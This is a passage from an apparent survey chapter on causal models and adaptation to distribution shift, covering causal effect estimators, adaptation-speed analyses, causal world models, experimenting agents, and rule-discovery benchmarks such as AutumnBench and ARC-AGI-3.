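In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested all three models in 40 simulated worlds. They kept each world and its treatment effect fixed and changed only which extra variables the models could see. The first version included the confounder itself. The second included a mediator, a variable through which the treatment has its whole effect. The third included an instrument, which influences who gets the treatment and affects the outcome only through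 it. The fourth included two noisy measurements of the confounder. All four versions contain enough information to identify the effect, but each requires a different calculation.

CausalFM had the lowest error with the instrument. In the other three versions, the lowest error came from TabPFN combined with a calculation the researchers chose to suit the available variables. CausalPFN and Do-PFN received the extra variables as ordinary columns, with no labels for their causal roles, and were given no mediator. CausalPFN's assumption also holds only when the confounder is in the table. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to them as estimators, but it's a reasonable test of whether they can infer which calculation to use from the data alone.

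Jung and colleagues also changed the worlds in two ways. Reversing the confounder's influence on the outcome leaves the treatment effect unchanged, so a good estimate should not change either, but CausalPFN's estimates often did. Strengthening the link from the mediator to the outcome doubles the effect, and Do-PFN's estimates followed this change poorly. The TabPFN combinations generally did better on both tests. When the researchers hid a confounder and supplied nothing in its place, the errors of most methods rose sharply.

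## Whether causal knowledge makes adaptation faster

With enough labelled examples from a new domain, a model can refit without any causal knowledge. But labels are often expensive, and causal knowledge may reduce the number a model needs.

In the ward outbreak, for example, infection causes scratching, and only the infection rate has changed. Suppose we test a random sample of patients to estimate the probability that a scratching patient is infected. Refitting that probability directly can use only the results of patients who scratch. A model that uses the fact that only the infection rate changed can estimate that rate from all the results, then apply Bayes' rule with the old rates of scratching among infected and uninfected patients. With 100 results, this is about as accurate as refitting with 300.

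The saving disappears if the model is wrong about what changed. If a new detergent makes uninfected patients scratch more, this model will keep predicting 1/3 no matter how many results arrive, while refitting will converge to the true value of 0.17.

### Counting what has to change

*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) generalises the first half of this example. It assumes that most shifts are sparse, meaning they change only one or a few mechanisms. A model with a separate part for each mechanism then has little to relearn.

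If A causes B and each variable has ten possible values, a model factored in the causal direction stores P(A) and P(B|A). P(A) takes 9 numbers, since the tenth probability follows from the others, and P(B|A) takes 9 for each value of A, for a total of 99. The reverse model stores P(B) and P(A|B), which also takes 99. Both models can fit any joint distribution, so they predict equally well until something changes. If only P(A) changes, the causal model has to re-estimate 9 numbers, while the reverse model has to re-estimate all 99, because a change in P(A) generally alters both P(B) and P(A|B).

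Bengio and colleagues prove that if part of a causal model has learned its mechanism correctly and that mechanism hasn't changed, the average gradient for that part's parameters is zero. Ordinary training on the new data therefore leaves that part mostly unchanged, without anyone having to specify which part to update.

They tested this with 100 training distributions and 100 random changes to P(A) for each. The causal model adapted faster, and the gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples. With more data, the two models were equally accurate.

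Bengio and colleagues then used adaptation speed to work out which variable is the cause. Their learner starts by giving the two causal directions equal probability. In each episode, a model for each direction adapts to a few examples from a changed distribution, and the learner raises the probability of the direction whose model predicted those examples better while adapting. Within 500 episodes, the probability of the correct direction was close to 1.

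### When the reverse model adapts faster

The parameter count doesn't quite explain these results. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training on one example at a time, don't depend on how many parameters have to change. After T examples, the expected excess loss is at most

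(δ/c + cB²) / (2√T),

where c sets the learning rate, B limits the size of the gradients, and δ is the squared distance between the old parameters and the best new ones. B is the same for both models here, so the difference comes from δ.

Their parameters are essentially log-odds, which makes the effect of an outbreak easy to follow. Bayes' rule in this form is

log-odds of infection given the symptom = log-odds of infection + log of the symptom's likelihood ratio.

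Raising the infection rate from 10% to 50% adds 2.2 to the log-odds of infection. The outbreak doesn't change the likelihood ratio, so the log-odds also rise by 2.2 both among patients who scratch and among those who don't. The causal model stores the infection rate, so it only has to change one parameter by 2.2. The reverse model has to change two parameters by 2.2 and also update the overall scratching rate. The squared distance between the old and new parameters is 4.8 for the causal model and 11.1 for the reverse model. When each variable has K possible values, the reverse model has to make the same change K times. Le Priol and colleagues use this to prove that its squared distance is at least K times the causal model's after any change to the cause.

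Changes to the effect are less favourable to the causal model. Suppose an intervention makes a fixed share of patients scratch whether or not they are infected. If that share is 90%, the squared distance is 12.8 for the causal model and 16.8 for the reverse one. If the share is 5%, the distances are 28.9 and 10.4, so the reverse model should adapt faster. Le Priol and colleagues' general formula implies that the causal model starts closer in this ward only if the new share is between about 45% and 98%.

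The table compares the parameter counts for ten values with the experimental results. The experiments used twenty values and 100 randomly generated pairs of old and new distributions for each kind of change.

| What changes | Causal model re-estimates | Reverse model re-estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the cause | 9 | 99 | Causal model faster |
| Response of the effect to one value of the cause | 9 | 99 | No significant advantage for the causal model |
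| Effect set independently of the cause | 90 | 99 | Reverse model faster, or neither, depending on how the distributions were generated |
| Same, but the variables were already independent | 90 | 9 | Reverse model starts closer (proved) |

The second row is where the counting argument fails most clearly. The third row is a bigger problem for inferring causes from adaptation speed, because a learner that saw only such changes could settle on the wrong direction. Averaging over equal numbers of changes to the cause and the effect restored the causal model's lead, but only for one of the two ways of generating distributions.

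That was also the one Bengio and colleagues had used. It makes the effect's values more evenly spread than the cause's, so the causal direction can usually be identified before anything changes. With ten values, calling the more evenly spread variable the effect is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. When Le Priol and colleagues removed this asymmetry, the causal model kept only a slight lead after changes to the cause.

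*Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) extends the distance calculation to models with a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex. It finds that the causal model and its alternative have equal distances when only the distribution of that attribute changes. In the other cases it covers, the causal model's distance is equal or shorter.

All of this concerns models that update their weights. A model that adapts in context takes no gradient steps, so the distance between two settings of its weights doesn't affect how fast it adapts. If the model is Bayes-optimal, its speed depends instead on which changes were common in training.

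### Sparse graphs and the direction of arrows

With more variables, a graph shows both which variables are directly connected and which way the arrows point. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) separates these two kinds of information in simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables. Every model has one small network per variable, and the models differ in which inputs each network receives. In the causal model, each network receives only its variable's direct causes. In another, each network receives direct causes and direct effects, so the model has the connections without the directions. In a "monolithic" model, each network receives everything.

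After an intervention on one variable, the models with restricted inputs adapted considerably faster than the monolithic ones. The causal model was only slightly faster than the other restricted models. Most of the speedup therefore seems to come from excluding irrelevant variables, which needn't involve causal direction. The monolithic models also overfitted badly when adapting to few examples.

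Causal direction mattered more for reliability before any adaptation. In the ward where everybody wears mittens, for example, a model that predicts infection from scratching goes badly wrong, while one that ignores scratching is unaffected. Scherrer and colleagues found throughout that models that used effects as inputs could fail drastically at predicting the causes of the altered variable, while the causal model didn't.

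But the causal model also ignored useful evidence. When nobody wears mittens, scratching is a good clue to infection, so the model that used both causes and effects had the best average score. The trade-off comes from the design, though. A model with the full causal graph could use Bayes' rule to reason from effects to causes, and stop doing so for a variable that someone has fixed. It would have to be given the identity of that variable or infer it.

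### Training on causal models that drift

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* puts causal structure into the training data instead of the network. It simulates data from causal models whose links change over time. A second random causal model takes time as its input and sets the strength of some links in the first. Only a few links drift in each dataset, consistent with the sparse-change assumption, and their changes can be correlated. The result can be covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or a mixture, depending on which variables become the inputs and the label.

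Extrapolating a trend without any labels from the new period is the extreme case of adapting with little new data. Of the 18 test datasets, eight are synthetic and ten are real. The table compares the network's results in later periods with the best result any other method achieved on each measure. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies, so lower is better.

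| Measure | Synthetic: drift-trained | Synthetic: best other | Real: drift-trained | Real: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.754 | 0.665 | 0.736 | 0.712 |
| ROC AUC | 0.844 | 0.749 | 0.822 | 0.820 |
| Calibration error | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.062 | 0.083 |

The improvement is large on the synthetic data and modest on the real data, where the difference in ROC AUC is well within the uncertainty. The synthetic datasets had stronger shifts on average, and real changes are probably harder to extrapolate. In one synthetic example with two moving clusters of points, the network shifted its decision boundary over three future periods, and its predictions became less confident with each period. Ordinary TabPFN mostly kept the old boundary.

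These results show that training on drift helps, but they provide less evidence about whether causal structure matters. Ordinary TabPFN also trained on about 30 million datasets from random causal models, but those models didn't drift. Changing how the network encodes time made little difference, so the training data account for most of the improvement. Testing whether causal structure matters would require training a third network on drifting relationships that were not generated by a causal graph.

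In later tests by Nguyen and colleagues, harmful shifts stayed harmful for this network, which is a reason not to expect too much from it.

### World models with and without graphs

A world model is a network that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and the agents' actions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) compares world models that receive a causal graph with one that doesn't. The agents perform coordination tasks, such as opening two doors in the right order or passing each other in a narrow corridor. The training data come from expert agents that sometimes act at random. These random actions are interventions because they break the link between what an agent does and what it was trying to achieve.

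The graph-informed model estimates a graph from the data and uses it to reduce the weight of inputs that seem to have no effect on the next state. The graph-free model is the same network without this step. When the agents could observe everything, both models were equally accurate on policies far outside the training data.

Within tasks, better graphs went with better predictions because a larger share of random actions improved both. Across all 1,240 trained models, the correlation between graph error and prediction error was negative, but this was another case of Simpson's paradox, since the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Separating the tasks made the correlation positive, as high as +0.59. It was +0.69 for the graph-free model, even though that model never received the graph. With the share of random actions fixed, the correlation fell to −0.01.

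The graph-free model still has causal knowledge, because it learned from interventions what actions do and stored this in its weights. The tie is also weaker evidence in the task with two doors, where the graph left 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs open. The method can weaken an input only for all predictions at once, so it can't represent a door that affects one variable but not another.

The graph did help after some changes to the environment. The table shows the ratio of the graph-informed model's error to the graph-free model's error when the agents' observations were partial or noisy.

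| Change | Error ratio |
|---|---|
| Room with two doors stretched, adding places never visited in training | 0.53 |
| Agents that walk off one edge reappear at the opposite edge | 1.03 |
| Doors' open and closed states swapped | 0.007 (for the agents' own states) |
| Corridor widened where agents pass | 0.96 |

In the stretched room, the graph hurt performance when the agents could see everything, because it suppressed useful inputs. Rotating the room by 90 degrees removed the benefit, because the coordinates in the graph no longer meant the same thing. No graph of the old connections could help when the rule of movement had changed.

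The very large benefit with swapped doors came from better predictions about the agents. Every model predicted the doors themselves badly, but the agents still moved by the old rules, and the graph kept the unfamiliar door states from spoiling predictions about them. This is close to the original sparse-change argument, because the unchanged part of the model kept working while another part failed.

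Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that the graph helps more widely than they conclude. They limit its benefit to partial observation and changed layouts, but the benefit with swapped doors was just as large under full observation. They also trained models on legal games of tic-tac-toe and tested them on games where a player moves out of turn. In the models with a graph, each square has its own small network, which receives only the inputs that the graph allows. These models predicted illegal moves as well as legal ones, while models without a graph did poorly. In legal games the board determines whose turn it is, so a model without a graph can learn to rely on the wrong one of the two. More random moves in training didn't fix this, because they varied where players moved but never whose turn it was.

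In these models, random graphs with the same number of arrows as the true graph gave errors up to 100,000 times as large. Even the model with the true training graph failed when the game changed so that marks fell to the bottom of the board, because the old graph contained no information about the new rule.

### Learning effects without finding the target

In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) give a world model better causal evidence instead of a graph. They save the exact state of a simulator and run it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Everything else is identical, so the difference between the two futures is the effect of the action. Their model learns to predict this difference. A control model trains on the same runs as separate examples, without training on the difference between them.

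On three robot-manipulation benchmarks, the comparison reduced errors in predicted effects by about 20% when physical properties such as mass changed. This result is convincing because the control rules out the extra data alone as an explanation. But training with the comparison from scratch made ordinary predictions less accurate. Adding it later, by fine-tuning an existing model, avoided this loss of accuracy in the tests.

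They also asked whether a model could identify which object an action directly affects. In a simulation with four objects and three irrelevant variables, a model that had to choose a single target picked an irrelevant variable in every test case. With training on the immediate effects, it chose correctly 99.95% of the time. But the model that predicted effects most accurately didn't identify a target. Its squared error was less than half that of the model that found the right target, even after the correlation with the irrelevant variables reversed. A model therefore doesn't need to identify exactly where an intervention acts to predict its effects well, at least with this much paired data.

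### How much evidence a graph takes

A causal graph reduces the data needed for adaptation only if someone has already collected enough data to find the graph. Song and Cai (2027) study this data requirement in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, for language-model agents that coordinate several services, such as payment and shipping. They first prove that the problem of the expert and the prize also arises for these agents, and that the resulting error can grow or shrink as it passes from one service to the next. A model without a graph could also avoid this error if it were trained on randomised actions.

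Their next theorem bounds how many interventions it takes to find every true arrow. If a graph has E arrows, an intervention occurs with probability at least q at each opportunity, and its effect is detectable with probability at least r, then

N ≥ log(E/d) / (qr)

opportunities per arrow are enough to find all of them with probability at least 1 − d. For 20 arrows, q = 0.5, r = 0.8 and a 5% chance of missing any, this comes to 15 opportunities per arrow.

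Fifteen opportunities is encouragingly few, but under the theorem a single apparent response is enough to add an arrow, and there is no limit on false arrows. An unrelated service that changed 5% of the time would have a 54% chance of gaining a false arrow over those 15 opportunities. The full system also checks that responses are consistent in direction and timing, which should help. Song and Cai report the clearest gains in tool-use tasks, where one service's state directly determines which actions another will accept. In dialogue and narrative tasks, a causal relation helped only when the agent received it in a form it could act on when making a decision.

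## Agents that must discover changed rules by acting

An agent that can act can collect its own interventional data. Passive records couldn't settle the causal direction in the ward with the skin infection, but an agent might settle it by giving mittens to 50 patients. About five would be infected if infection causes scratching, and probably one or none if scratching causes infection. The agent still has to know which experiment to run and how to interpret the result.

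### Learning to experiment

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on a large family of small causal systems. Each system had five variables, one hidden, and every possible causal link had a strength of −1, 0 or 1, which allows 59,049 systems. In each episode the agent had four steps to investigate a new system. At each step it set one visible variable to 5 and saw how the others responded. The experimenters then set a random visible variable to −5, and the agent had to pick the variable with the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and merely avoiding the variable at −5 earns about 0.

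The agents were tested with fixed weights on 408 systems, none of which had appeared in training, even with the variables relabelled. Agents that intervened did better than agents that could only look up cases where a variable happened to equal 5. The overall difference was marginally significant (p = 0.06), but it was clear where a hidden common cause distorted the correlations.

Agents that chose their own interventions also did significantly better than agents given random ones, but doing so may take less skill than it seems. Four random choices among four variables cover only 2.7 different variables on average, so an agent that tries each variable once already has an advantage.

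The task doesn't require a causal graph either. The effects are linear, so apart from noise, setting a variable to −5 has the opposite effect of setting it to 5. The agent can remember which variable fell furthest (or rose least) when it set X to 5, and pick that one when the experimenters set X to −5. It could work out the arrows between the visible variables from the four results together, but it doesn't need to. A follow-up with quadratic effects rules out this trick, though not similar ones.

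These agents practised experimenting throughout their training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent could instead learn to experiment only from records of an expert doing it. The expert intervened on each of five variables in turn, then used the results to maximise a particular variable. A transformer learned to imitate these actions. Its training data covered 1,277 causal graphs, and variable D did not influence variable E in any of them, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. The agent found this new link by experimenting and earned close to the maximum reward.

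Lampinen and colleagues also checked whether the agent was using shortcuts like the one above, such as repeating whichever intervention had changed the target variable most, with its sign reversed if necessary. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly better than any of the shortcuts. Agents that could only watch the system before acting did much worse. Agents also generalised less well when trained on only 428 different graphs, and poorly when trained on only 195.

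This success is consistent with the self-delusion of a model that imitates an expert who knows where the prize is. In the successful case, the expert started out ignorant and acted on results that the imitator could also see, so its actions contained no hidden information.

The same work includes an experiment on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The model had to find out whether a game rewarded objects with a unique colour, shape or texture. The four worked games in its prompt covered only two of these possibilities. The model could still discover and use the third, but only when the worked games included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

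### Kinds of change

All these systems stay the same while the agent investigates them. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey agents with fixed weights whose environment changes while they are still collecting evidence about it. They classify changes by what changes, how the change unfolds and how much of it the agent can observe. The change may affect, for example, the rewards, the effects of actions or which button does what. It may be sudden or gradual, and the old conditions may return. The agent may receive a description of the new conditions or have to detect a hidden change point.

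These distinctions matter because a change makes only some of the old evidence obsolete. If the rewards move, an agent's knowledge of how to get around is still good. If two buttons swap functions, as in ForkWorld, the agent's map is still right, but what it learned from pressing those buttons is now misleading. Run and Ding point out that such evidence can become useful again when the old conditions return, so an agent loses something by discarding it.

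Reward reversals are probably the simplest case. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and at some point they swap. An agent always plays the machine with the higher average so far, and before the swap it has won 80 of 100 plays on the first and 2 of 10 on the second. After the swap, the first machine's average falls towards 20% but shouldn't drop below the second's recorded 20% except by luck, so the agent can get stuck on the worse machine.

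An agent that knows the machines can swap does much better. If it is 95% sure that the first machine is the good one, three losses in a row reduce this to 23%, and it can switch without trying the second machine again. But an agent can also stay after a win and switch after a loss, which requires no inference. This rule wins 68% of the time in stable periods, compared with 80% for always playing the better machine, and it recovers from a swap almost at once. A good score on a reversal task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has detected the reversal. Ignoring a single loss but switching after several would be stronger evidence.

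Sometimes an agent has to try an option just for the information. *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (Jin, Hung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two options and four hidden states, which change regardless of what the agent does. The table shows the average rewards.

| | State A | State B | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Option 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

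If we ignore noise, an agent that gets 0.4 from option 1 must be in state A or B. It should stay with option 1 in A and switch in B, so it needs to try option 2 to find out which state it is in. If the two states are equally likely, option 2 also gives 0.4 on average, so the agent loses no expected reward by trying it. An agent that gets 0.6 must be in C or D, and option 1 is better in both. Trying option 2 would show which of the two it is in, but the agent would lose reward and the result wouldn't change its choice.

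Jin and colleagues' algorithms recognise states by such reward patterns and never estimate how one state leads to another. In simulations, they had lower regret than standard methods when the patterns were distinct and up to date. The algorithms performed poorly when rewards were noisy, or when the state changed between trying one option and trying the other.

### Spotting a changed rule

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent notices that a rule has changed. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and the game of Nim. The agent first explores a world with no goal or time limit, and can reset it at any time. In the change-detection task, the agent then enters a version of that world in which one rule changes partway through, and must report the first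 step at which the world departs from the old rules. The right step scores 1, a later one gets partial credit, and an earlier one scores 0.

The agent knows from the instructions that a rule will change and only has to find out when. It doesn't have to identify the rule or adapt to the new one. A high score therefore requires a good model of the old world but little understanding of the new one. In a deterministic world, a long list of past moves and their results would be enough if it covered the situation where the change first appears. An agent would score poorly by guessing. Recognising a familiar game would help it learn the old rules sooner, but it would still have to detect the change.

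The study compared 517 people with five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. People did better in every world and on every type of task. However, the comparison favors people, because the "human" score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 people's results, while each model had one attempt. The models also date from 2025 and are several generations old, so the gap may well have shrunk.

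How the models explored is more informative than the gap itself. Resetting and waiting each made up 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7% of every model's. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before. This is a simple controlled experiment, because if the same moves from the same starting point lead to a different result, something other than the moves must have caused the difference.

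Warrier and colleagues also found that the models often kept relying on the old rules after detecting that new observations contradicted them. This was most noticeable in a different task, where the models had to predict a masked part of the grid.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to seven actions, and must discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs compared with first-time human players, so blind search lowers the score.

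The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except for the March figure, which is from the original paper.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | All frontier models | Below 1% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

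Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, a record at the time, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Less than six weeks later, GPT-6 more than tripled that score.

A model's score can depend heavily on what it can carry from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups at the same reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the system also preserved its hidden reasoning. The model could evidently work out the rules, so in the first set-up it probably had trouble retaining them. GPT-6's listed score matches the result from the second set-up, and the other recent scores may well come from similar set-ups.

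Trial and error can't explain scores this high. At its maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It probably didn't recognise whole games either, because ARC Prize doesn't publish the full set used in these tests, though it may have recognised ingredients such as mazes, guards and patrols. Astra also kept notes on objects, coordinates and rules in its own shorthand, which is good evidence that it worked out the mechanics explicitly.

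The very low scores of early 2026 probably reflected difficulty perceiving the games as much as difficulty finding their rules. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink et al., 2026) translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people needed.

Their own benchmark consists of 70 text games with hidden rules and hidden goals. In one game, the player can build a bridge across a barrier, but the bridge is too short to cross a triple barrier. The player can enter a practice mode and discover that standing on a "~" triples the bridge's length. In another game, stepping over an underscore reverses the order of the goal sequence. Limited lives and steps restrict guessing, but the score doesn't penalise exploration within those limits.

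Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. When given a short description of the rules and the winning conditions, but no advice on strategy, it won 69 and hardly used the practice mode. Finding out the rules was therefore harder for it than using them. But the experiment doesn't show whether Gemini had trouble because it didn't know what its actions did, or because it knew this but not what it was supposed to achieve. Supplying only the winning conditions would help to distinguish these explanations.

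Claude Opus 5, the strongest model that Battleday and colleagues tested, won 50 games. Running it inside an agent system that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games did not improve its results on the two hardest tiers of DiG-bench. So a system that does very well on one set of unfamiliar games is not necessarily better at discovering the rules of another.

### Writing the rules as a program

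Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, have the language model write its understanding of a game as a program. The surrounding system checks the program's predictions against every past move and uses the program to search for a plan. It then carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with this system, compared with 58.7% in its usual coding tool. Fable 5 may have seen some of these games before, since they had been public for months, but that can't explain the difference because both set-ups used the same model. On the 21 public DiG-bench games, GPT-6 Astra won 19 without the system and all 21 with it.

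The table shows what happened when Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the system. They used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten ARC-AGI-3 games that take people the most actions.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| Past moves not used to check the program | 62.3% |
| No search for plans within the program | 59.2% |
| Rules written in prose | 58.8% |
| No stop at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

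Removing the stop after a wrong prediction hurt performance the most. In one game, each refuelling station works only once. Without the stop, the agent assumed it could reuse them, continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy. The agent can't tell from a wrong prediction alone which rule it has misunderstood, but stopping lets it investigate before it wastes more actions on a false model.

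A program can also preserve knowledge for a long time. In a large maze world, the agent learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until something blocks the way or the ice ends. About 25,000 actions later, it used this rule to plan a 38-action route in a new room, and every action went as predicted.

### Locked doors

The rules in these games are hidden but don't change, so even a perfect score doesn't show that an agent can cope when a rule it has learned stops holding. Run and Ding also argue that success on new tasks isn't enough to show that an agent adapts to change. But a changed rule can be hard to distinguish from a fixed rule the agent only partly knows. For example, a player who steps over the underscore finds that the old order of goals no longer works, but a fuller version of the rule covers what works both before and after that step.

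*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to causal graphs that seem to change. Pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked, so the arrow from pushing to opening seems to be present at some times and absent at others. Their model has one causal graph for each condition, such as locked or unlocked, and a rule that determines from the observed state which graph applies.

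The agent earns a curiosity reward for reaching states where it is unsure which arrows exist in the causal graph. An arrow it considers 50% likely adds one bit to this reward, while one it considers 95% likely adds only 0.29 bits. In those states, the agent sets variables itself to see what they affect. Zhao and colleagues prove that such interventions determine the graph for a given condition if, for every arrow, at least one intervention changes exactly one of the two variables the arrow connects.

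The lock has to affect what the agent observes, however. If a locked door looks the same as an unlocked one, the rule has to assign both to the same graph. Curiosity may not help much either, because an agent that has pushed many unlocked doors is confident about the arrow and earns little for testing the next door.

Experiments give mixed evidence that the interventions help. In a simulated chemistry task with unfamiliar states, the full method predicted 63.2% correctly in one version, compared with 57.8% for the best rival and 48.3% for the same method without its intervention tests. In another version, the full method scored 52.0%, and removing the tests lowered this only to 50.4%. Results also varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 14 points.

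An agent that writes programs could represent a real change of rules in much the same way. Suppose each refuelling station could be used repeatedly at first, but only once after an unannounced change. No single rule would fit the whole record, so the program would keep failing the check against past moves until it included a switch between two rules. The agent could also drop the old moves and fit a new program to the recent ones. It would play just as well under the new rule, but would have to relearn the old rule if it returned.
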